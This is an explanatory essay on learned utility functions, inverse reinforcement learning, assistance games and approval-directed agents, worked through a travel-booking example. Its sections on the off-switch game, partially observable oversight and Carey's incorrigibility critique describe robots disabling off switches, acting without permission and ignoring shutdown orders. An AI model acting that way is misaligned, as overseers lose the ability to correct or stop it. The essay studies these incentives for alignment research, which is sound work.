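# Learned utility functions as proxies for human preferences, and when an agent should depart from them

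## What a learned utility function is, and when an agent might depart from it

A learned utility function is a machine's estimate of how much people value different outcomes, based on how they behave. A navigation app, for example, might form one from the routes that drivers take. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for the goals that would best explain someone's observed choices. A system can then use the estimate to plan, by comparing the actions available to it and taking the one whose results it estimates people value most.

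A learned utility function is an approximation of people's preferences, because their choices reveal only part of what they care about. An agent that acts on it will eventually encounter an option that scores well but that the people concerned would dislike. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about what the agent should do in that case.

### Reward, utility and policy

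Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that scores what happens at one step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. Its example of a task with a known reward is chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

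A policy is a rule for choosing. For every situation, or state, it gives the probability of each available action. A good policy has to look ahead, since a move that gains nothing now may win the game later, and the standard way to write this down is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

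Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the highest Q of any action in s′. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q.

Economists tend to write "utility" where computer scientists write "reward", and Rawat and Rust treat the two as names for the same function. When a decision consists of a single choice, such as buying a ticket, an option's reward, value and utility are the same number.

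Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, but outside games the reward is hard to write down. Nobody has a formula, for example, for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, avoids this problem by starting from behaviour and finding a reward that would account for it.

Imitation learning is a simpler approach that copies the behaviour itself, without assuming anything about what the person wanted. But it has trouble in situations that the records do not cover. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so past sales provide little direct evidence about what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their choices under tax rates Denmark had never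 tried. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

The same reasoning applies to machines that act for people. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on it improved the quality of routes worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of inverse reinforcement learning in the real world. A learned utility function is valuable mainly because it can be applied to new cases, but nobody has yet checked whether it matches people's preferences in those cases.

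### How the inference works

Behaviour alone does not reveal a preference. A traveller who buys the slower ticket may enjoy long journeys, or may have misread the timetable. An IRL algorithm therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce that person's actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three in common use. The optimality model has the person always take a best action. The maximal causal entropy model has the person pursue reward while also getting some credit for keeping their choices varied. Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, has the person usually choose well and sometimes slip:

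probability of a choice ∝ exp(value / β)

To turn this into actual probabilities, one computes exp(value/β) for each option and divides by the total. The number β measures how noisy the person is. As β approaches 0 the person always takes the best option, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes random. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe such a person as someone who occasionally errs when little is at stake. (Skalse and Abate, among others, multiply the value by β instead of dividing by it, so that a large β in their formula means a reliable chooser.)

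Suppose an assistant books travel for one person and has a record of their earlier bookings. It assumes that the traveller's utility is a weighted sum of two features of the ticket, the price and the hours of travel, and it has to find the weights. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also uses a weighted sum of features, which is a common form. The traveller once paid 250 for a three-hour journey when a six-hour journey cost 150.

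Take two candidate utility functions. In one, an hour of the traveller's time is worth 100:

utility = −(price/100) − hours

The faster ticket then has a utility of −5.5 and the slower one −7.5, so the traveller chose the better option by a margin of 2. Under the other candidate, an hour is worth only 20, so the weight on hours falls to 0.2. The faster ticket scores −3.1 and the slower one −2.7, which makes the booking a small mistake. How strongly the booking favours the first candidate depends on β.

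| β | Probability of the booking if an hour is worth 100 | Probability of the booking if an hour is worth 20 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 17% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 40% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 55% | 49% | 1.1 |

The assistant can infer a good deal from one booking if it assumes the traveller chooses carefully, but almost nothing if it assumes the traveller chooses erratically. The odds from each booking multiply, so with β at 1, five bookings like this one favour the first candidate by about 51 to 1.

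The noise in a person's choices can come from carelessness. Economists who use the same formula usually attribute it instead to things the person sees and the observer does not, as Rawat and Rust explain. Someone who chooses perfectly on the basis of ten considerations will look erratic to an observer who has recorded only two. The formula can treat the effect of the other eight as noise, without showing the observer what they were.

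Some questions also stay open however many choices the algorithm sees. Multiplying every utility and β by the same number, for instance, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. More generally, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust call the identification problem. The behavioural model may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate hold that all three standard models are, because people are far more complicated than any of them.

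An algorithm can output its results in two ways. The first is a point estimate, a single best guess that the agent then uses as if it were certain. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produces a point estimate by adjusting the parameters of one reward function to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In the travel example, the point estimate is the function in which an hour is worth 100.

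A posterior keeps all the candidate reward functions and gives each a probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward function after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the data under that function. If the assistant initially considered the two candidates equally likely, then after five bookings it would give the first a probability of about 98 per cent and the second about 2 per cent. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a posterior to look for a policy that does well on average across the candidates or, for a more cautious agent, one that does tolerably in the bad cases. It also uses the posterior to choose the situation in which the next demonstration would be most informative.

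Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process cannot learn more about the reward, it can replace its posterior over reward functions with the average reward function and behave exactly as before. The spread of the posterior matters once the agent can learn more, for example by asking.

### The travel assistant's choice

Now the traveller needs a new ticket, and the assistant finds two. It plans with its point estimate, utility = −(price/100) − hours.

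| | Price | Hours | Estimated utility | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 300 | 5 | −8 | None |
| Ticket B | 150 | 5 | −6.5 | The traveller must send a passport scan to an unknown reseller |

Ticket B scores 1.5 higher. The utility function has no term for the passport scan, because none of the earlier bookings involved one. Leaving the term out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the assistant acts as if the traveller doesn't care who holds a copy of the passport, though it has no evidence for that.

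The traveller might well object. If they would mind sending the scan more than paying an extra 150 or travelling for another hour and a half, then ticket A is the better purchase and the estimate has ranked the two tickets wrongly. Some travellers would feel that way, while others would send the scan without hesitation.

A posterior over the two weights would not help here. The tickets take equally long, so B scores 1.5 higher whether an hour is worth 100 or 20, and every candidate utility function in which the traveller prefers to pay less will favour B. More bookings of the old kind would make the assistant surer of the weights without changing its choice. To hesitate over B, the assistant would have to allow that something outside its list of features might matter to the traveller, or draw on some other source of knowledge. A modern assistant may have such knowledge from reading about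 identity theft and about how people feel when strangers ask for their documents, none of which enters a utility function fitted to prices and hours.

### The question in Christiano's words

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the general form of this problem in *Learn policies or goals?*, a short post on his blog about controlling AI systems. The post probably dates from 2015 or early 2016, since he last edited the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016) on 2 February of that year.

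Christiano had earlier proposed that AI systems should take whichever action people would most approve of, and other researchers had replied that goals are easier to learn than good decisions. He answered that an agent seeking approval could itself use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one way to find out what people would approve of. He then asked, "So why bother with the indirection?", since an agent that infers what people want could simply act on the result. His reply was that an agent seeking approval treats the learned utility function as a tool that it knows is only approximate. It can therefore depart from the function's advice whenever it "predicts that the users would object" to what would happen otherwise.

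An agent departs from its learned utility function when it takes any action other than the one the function ranks highest. The assistant departs if it buys ticket A, or if it holds off buying and asks the traveller about the scan. On Christiano's wording, a prediction is enough to justify departing, even if nobody has complained yet. This matters in the travel case because by the time the traveller sees the booking and protests, the reseller already has the passport scan.

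Departing from the estimate can also be a mistake. An assistant that bought ticket A for a traveller who cared nothing about the scan would have wasted 150, and one that abandoned its estimate whenever it could imagine a complaint would make little use of what it had learned. An assistant therefore needs a principle for deciding when a predicted objection should outweigh the estimate, and researchers have proposed three main ones.

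One view is that the agent should stay uncertain about what people want and treat their reactions as evidence. An assistant unsure how the traveller feels about the passport scan then has its own reason to ask before buying. Christiano thinks the agent should aim for approval by taking the action that its overseer (the person whose judgement of its actions counts) would rate highest after considering it, and should use the learned utility function only to help predict that rating. The remaining view is that designers should set fixed limits that hold regardless of the estimate, such as a rule that the assistant never sends out a passport scan without the traveller's explicit consent, however large the saving.

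## First view: infer what people want and stay uncertain about it

An agent can try to give people what they want without ever treating its estimate of their wants as final. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued for designing agents this way. They hold that such an agent will often defer to people, letting their decisions replace its own, because doing so serves the goal it already has. If the agent proposes a plan and someone objects, that is evidence that the plan is worse than it had estimated. Designers therefore don't need a separate rule requiring the agent to obey.

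The argument uses a model called an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, h, m; θ), where s is the state, h is the person's action, m is the machine's action, and θ stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior over θ, updates it by watching what the person does, and tries to maximise the expected total reward.

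Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if alone while the machine observes. In an assistance game, the person can take the machine's learning into account. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call the person's actions pedagogic when they serve partly to convey the goal, and the machine's responses pragmatic when it interprets those actions as deliberate signals. For instance, a traveller might pay slightly more to buy directly from the airline so that their booking assistant learns to avoid resellers. The machine has a reason to ask questions, since knowing more about θ lets it earn more reward later.

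### The off-switch game

A machine with any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed a very small assistance game, the off-switch game, to test whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed, which yields U, or switch it off, which yields 0.

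The travel assistant from the previous section faces this kind of choice over ticket B, the cheap one that requires sending a passport scan to an unknown reseller. Suppose booking is worth +10 if the traveller doesn't mind sending the scan and −30 if the traveller minds a great deal, while not booking is worth 0. The assistant gives the first case a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

| What the assistant does | Traveller does not mind (0.8) | Traveller minds (0.2) | Expected value |
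|---|---|---|---|
| Books ticket B at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Describes the booking and waits | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Drops the booking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the traveller will veto the booking in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, which is the expected value of waiting minus that of the best alternative:

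Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value under the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action when it is worth U. In the travel example, Δ = 8 − 2 = 6.

Their Theorem 1 covers a perfectly rational human, who allows the action whenever U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is a version of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero before anything irreversible happens.

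The theorem holds even for a very confident robot, but the incentive to wait can become tiny. If the assistant put the chance of the traveller minding at one in a thousand, booking at once would be worth 9.96 and waiting 9.99. If interrupting the traveller reduced the value of waiting by even 0.05, booking without asking would be the better choice. In the off-switch game, waiting has no such drawback, and the main results depend on that.

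An assistant with a point estimate has no incentive to wait. If it took the booking to be worth its average value of 2, a flawless traveller could only confirm its decision to book, and a traveller who vetoed good bookings 1 per cent of the time would reduce the value of waiting to 1.98. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot that is certain of U does best by waiting only if the human is perfectly rational.

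The human's choice also has to depend on U. If the robot models the off switch as being triggered at random, waiting can never be better than the better of acting and switching off. A random veto that cancelled half of all bookings would leave the assistant with an expected value of 1, because it would cancel good and bad bookings at the same rate.

All of this concerns an agent whose goal is already to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that let people change them, objects that giving an AI system this goal is a difficult open problem. It instead proposes a construction that can start from any goal. The off-switch result therefore shows what follows if designers succeed in making an agent aim to satisfy people's preferences, but not how they could do so.

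### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes veto good actions and approve bad ones. Suppose the traveller makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

This exceeds the 2 from booking at once only if e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The assistant should therefore ask a traveller who is wrong a third of the time, but not one who is wrong half the time.

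Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that a calculation of this sort works for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. The two kinds of error can have different effects. If a traveller approves every request without reading it, waiting is worth 2, the same as not asking, but if the traveller refuses every request, waiting is worth nothing.

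Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves studied a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is 10, the traveller approves a good booking 73 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth about 5.6. When β is 100, those figures are 52 and 43 per cent, and waiting is worth about 1.6, less than booking at once is worth.

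They also derived a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The term π′(U) measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive to wait is therefore strong when the robot is very unsure and the human responds to what is at stake, and weak when the robot has good grounds for confidence and the human often overrules it for no good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has reliable information about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge whether the car is doing it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

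Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of what each customer in a population wanted. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, so the formula is not a reason to make a robot as uncertain as possible. The robot's usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

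Another limitation of the off-switch game is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. A related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that the robot's incentive to defer disappears once it has learned all it can.

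### When the agent knows something the human does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows about the action, but a person supervising a capable AI system often will not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that each side sees only part of the situation, and shows that the best strategy sometimes has the AI act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

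Their main example is about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. An AI assistant has code for the job that suits only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
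|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A human with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and agrees. Counting a refusal as 0, the average payoff over the four cases is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code, which the human still refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0. Skipping the question helps because the assistant knows that running old-version code can lose at most 1.

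Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. If the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks permission every time when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the human can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

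Acting without permission is good for the human in these examples, because the payoffs are by definition what the human wants. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, and that an assistant that avoids oversight to maximise such a function is more worrying. They also assume that asking does not itself reduce the payoff, that the game lasts one round and that the human is rational.

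Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes how ignorance can stop a person from objecting. A warehouse robot proposes to snatch an item from a high shelf. The move is worth 430 to the operator on average if the shelf is sound, and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors can detect the bad bracket, but the operator on the floor knows only that 30 per cent of such proposals are hazardous. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve the move if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that has found a bad bracket and can predict her answer goes ahead without asking, and the stack is likely to fall.

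The failure disappears if both sides understand a request for permission to mean that the robot has found a hazard. The operator then stops the move, and the pair gains an average of 96 per proposal compared with never asking. Tong also shows that the two can reach this understanding over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from accidents and from when the robot asks. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) had already extended the off-switch game to repeated decisions and used the extended game to train pairs of language models that committed fewer safety violations in simulated tool-use tasks.

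A traveller who has never heard of identity theft might likewise approve the passport scan. The approval would mostly reflect their ignorance of the risk, so an assistant that took it as strong evidence of their preferences would be making a mistake. The assistant could avoid this by modelling what the traveller knows as well as what they want, or by explaining the risk before asking.

### Learning from a series of orders

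The off-switch game ends after a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and learns from them what its owner wants. Its model, called a supervision POMDP, is a partially observable Markov decision process, which means the agent cannot see part of the state. Here the hidden part is the owner's preferences. At each step the owner orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one.

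The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, as it was for the tickets. The human knows the weights and is noisily rational. In most of the analysis, earlier actions do not affect later steps, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot, which carries out every order, with an IRL robot, which estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that the estimate ranks highest. They measure obedience as the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is the reward the robot gains by making its own choice:

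autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to earn a positive one.

The paper's first theorem states that the best robot is an IRL robot that plans with the average of its posterior over the weights, and that its autonomy advantage is never negative. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of each action depends only on the average weights. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is one of its options, so its choice can't be worse on average. A further theorem shows that this robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human makes mistakes, a robot that always obeys earns less reward on average than this robot does.

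An assistant of this kind would help a traveller who knows what they want but occasionally clicks on the wrong fare. Once it had seen enough bookings, it could recognise the mistake and correct it. People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the long run, but the assistant takes longer to learn what they want because their instructions are less informative.

Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. They drew the weights at random at the start of each run and drew new features for every action at each step. Their robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the observed orders most probable. It earned more than an obedient robot, and its advantage grew towards the maximum possible. As this happened, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best.

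The maximum likelihood estimate is a point estimate, so using it seems at odds with the advice to stay uncertain. Milli and colleagues found it safer than averaging over the posterior in two respects. After a single order, a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate will obey if any set of weights would make the ordered action the best choice, whereas a robot that averages over its posterior may disobey because its prior outweighs the order. The maximum likelihood robot also behaves the same way if its designers get β wrong, since a different β rescales all the weights without changing which action ranks highest.

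Point estimates have different effects in the off-switch game and the supervision model because the robot makes a different decision in each. In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to seek the human's judgement, and it has no reason to if it is certain of the answer. In Milli's supervision model, the robot has already received the order and only decides how much weight to give it. A point estimate that ignores the prior leads it to give the first order more weight.

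### The wrong list of features

The theorem about the autonomy advantage assumes that the robot's model is correct. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's assumptions are wrong (misspecification) by giving it the wrong list of features.

When the list left out features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it would have with the correct list. Its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning people would have been better off with a robot that did as it was told. The robot obeyed more often than with the correct list when the list included extra, irrelevant features, but its advantage was still positive and converged to the maximum as it learned to ignore them.

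Geometry explains much of the difference. If a robot sees only one feature, the best action must be the one with the most or the least of it, whatever weight the robot gives that feature. If there are ten actions, the other eight can never be best, and the robot will refuse an order for any of them, however good the human's reasons. With more features, more of the actions can be best. With nine or more randomly drawn features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so the robot can always find weights that explain a first order.

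The travel assistant also refuses a reasonable order if the traveller explicitly asks for ticket A. Ticket B is better on price and hours, the only features the assistant considers, so it takes the order for a mistake, buys ticket B and sends off the passport scan. If its list of features had included whether a booking sends documents to a third party, it could have explained the order by the traveller's wish to avoid that.

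Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. This is sound advice, but it helps only if the one that matters is among them.

They also propose ways to make the robot more obedient while it is still learning. One is policy mixing, in which the robot obeys with some probability on each round and otherwise acts on its estimate. If that probability shrinks to zero over time, the robot still reaches the maximum advantage in the end. The simplest version is a burn-in period, in which the robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds and then acts on its estimate.

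The burn-in period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, can double as a test for missing features. For each order, the robot fitted weights to that order alone and checked whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. A robot with a complete list of features should pass nearly every time, because a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate obeys any first order that some set of weights can explain. If the pass rate was not close to 100 per cent, the robot concluded that its list was incomplete and obeyed every order from then on. Otherwise, it began to act on its estimate. A robot that used the test performed better than one that did not when features were missing, and equally well when the list was complete.

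The test had favourable conditions in the simulations because every feature varied at every step, so a missing feature affected the human's orders from the start. In the travel case, the passport scan might not come up until the eleventh booking. Price and hours would then explain all ten burn-in orders, and the assistant would pass the test and stop obeying automatically before the scan came up.

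Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the test can also miss an error that is present all along. He imagines a human who repeatedly orders the better of two actions, and a robot that, because of a programming error, registers both as the same action. The robot's model predicts every order correctly, so the robot gets a perfect score. When the burn-in ends and the robot starts choosing that action for itself, it always carries out the worse version.

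A travel assistant could fail in the same way if its software treated the airline's fare and a reseller's fare as the same option whenever the price and flight times matched. After the traveller booked with the airline ten times, the assistant would count ten successful predictions and then buy from the reseller. In Carey's most serious case, the better action is shutting down, and the robot passes the test but permanently ignores shutdown orders.

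Carey traces the problem to the autonomy theorem's assumption that the robot's posterior is correct. The theorem guarantees that departing from orders does no harm on average only if that assumption holds. A robot with a faulty reward function or a faulty prior can lose value each time it disobeys, so Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that would still work if the rest of the system were wrong. Milli and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until the robots' models are much better.

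### How far assistance games now scale

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because in principle a machine has to plan for every belief it might come to hold about the person's goal, and the computation quickly becomes unmanageable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games that a machine can solve exactly because one action by the person is enough to reveal the goal. In these games, ordinary IRL can leave the machine unsure of the goal. They demonstrate this with a simple block-building task.

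In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. Earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals, while this game has more than 10^400. The building area is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. The pair earns +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

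Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts behaviour directly according to the reward it earns. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and reduced its reward. One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might try to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward in an assistance game removes that incentive.

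The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero also predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The search uses those predictions to compare plans, so uncertainty about the house affects each decision.

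The table shows the assistants' results on houses that were not used in their training. A simulated person built the rest of each house.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An assistance game also needs a model of how people behave, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and checked how well each model predicted what those people did. Noisy rationality, the assumption behind most of the theory above, predicted their actions worst. A simulated builder trained on it completed 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while the real people completed 42 per cent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well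 but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a hybrid, which used an imitation model to suggest likely actions and a search to choose among them. The hybrid completed 44 per cent of a house in five minutes.

Real people then built the same house alone, with an AssistanceZero assistant trained on the hybrid model, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants were impressed that when someone corrected one or two wrongly placed blocks by removing them, it often removed the others that were wrong for the same reason.

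The Berkeley researchers hoped for this behaviour, since the assistant treats an objection as evidence and revises much more of its plan than the block in question. But the Minecraft game leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that something may matter to the person that the model cannot represent, like the passport scan. Every possible house is an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant's hypotheses always include the right one.

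Describing goals in ordinary language could help with this, because it does not restrict the agent to a fixed list of features. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to open-ended preferences that change during a conversation, and represents the agent's uncertainty as probabilities over goals written in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar model to decide when an assistant built on a large language model should ask the user a question. Such an assistant could consider the hypothesis that a user "does not want strangers to hold a copy of their passport" even if no designer had listed it.

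Such an assistant still needs a model of how users behave. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to play the user, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that simulators trained on real users' messages produced better assistants than simulators only told to act like users. Using a larger language model to play the user did not produce stronger assistants.

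## Second view: seek approval and use the inferred utility function as one means

An agent in an assistance game pays attention to an objection because it is evidence about what the person wants. Paul Christiano proposed an agent with a more direct reason to pay attention, since its only aim is to take the actions its overseer would approve of. Inferring what people value is then one way to predict their approval, and the agent can set the inference aside when other evidence predicts approval better.

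Christiano described the design in a December 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*. Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, hosts that essay and several others that develop the design.

### The decision rule

The essay imagines an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

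chosen action = the action a that maximises E[rating(a)]

Ratings run from 0 to 1, and E is the average under the agent's beliefs about what Hugh would say.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh does not have to rate each one himself. If an agent can answer questions in ordinary language, Christiano suggests asking it what number Hugh would give if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action is. In 2014 this was a thought experiment, but language models can now attempt such questions.

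The rule depends on what the traveller would say about the passport scan after hours of thought, once they understood the risk, so an agent that follows it properly cannot exploit their ignorance.

The overseer rates actions rather than outcomes, which makes the agent less than optimal. For example, an approval-directed chess program plays the moves its owner would think good, so it can miss moves that an ideal program would play but whose purpose its owner would never see.

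### Why seeking approval could match IRL

Researchers who favored having machines learn goals pointed out that people leave plenty of evidence about their goals, whereas feedback on a machine's individual decisions is hard to obtain. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replied that an agent seeking approval can use all the same evidence. He asks the reader to imagine trying to please an alien overseer. One simple strategy is to watch the aliens, use IRL to work out what they value, and help them get it. An agent might start with another strategy or later find a better one, but in the long run it should earn at least as much approval as it would by using this one.

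The argument is informal, but it resembles the theorem of Milli and colleagues that a robot with correct beliefs loses nothing on average by making its own choice. The action that IRL recommends is always one of the agent's options. If the agent's predictions are right on average, it will pass over that action only for one that the overseer would rate at least as highly on average. If each prediction can be wrong by up to ε, then

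rating of the agent's action ≥ rating of the IRL action − 2ε

At worst, the agent overrates its own choice by ε and underrates the IRL action by ε. If its predictions are accurate to within 0.05, it can lose at most 0.1 on the rating scale by following them.

This compares ratings, so it shows only that the overseer would be at least as satisfied. Whether people end up better off also depends on how good the overseer's judgement is.

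Christiano thinks the agent needs little direct data about approval. It has to confirm the hypotheses that the overseer takes actions that lead to desired outcomes, and that the overseer approves of actions that do. It can then learn from the overseer's ordinary behaviour which outcomes those are. The second hypothesis is a special case of the first, because giving a rating is also an action. If a travel assistant has learned that its user books tickets to get what they want, it could guess that they rate tickets for the same reason, even if it has never seen a rating.

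Christiano also sees an advantage in leaving the method open. Designers who compare two IRL algorithms must already have a standard for judging which is better. If they make approval the standard and give it to the agent, the agent can improve the algorithm too. Suppose the assistant first assumes that the traveller is equally error-prone at all times, then notices that they regret most of the bookings they make after midnight. An agent committed to its original behavioural model would keep treating those bookings as ordinary evidence. An approval-directed agent can change the model, or stop using IRL altogether, if that helps it predict what the traveller would endorse. Christiano values this flexibility because he does not expect anyone to find the "right" IRL algorithm soon, and is not sure that one exists.

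### The travel assistant's predicted ratings

The assistant's learned utility function favours ticket B, which costs 150 less than ticket A but requires the passport scan. Suppose the assistant also predicts the traveller's ratings. It expects them to rate ticket A at 0.9, because it is a sound choice but a little expensive. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the traveller would be happy to send the scan and rate ticket B at 1, and a 30 per cent chance that they would object and rate it at 0.

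| | Estimated utility | Rating if the traveller does not mind (0.7) | Rating if the traveller minds (0.3) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | −8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ticket B | −6.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

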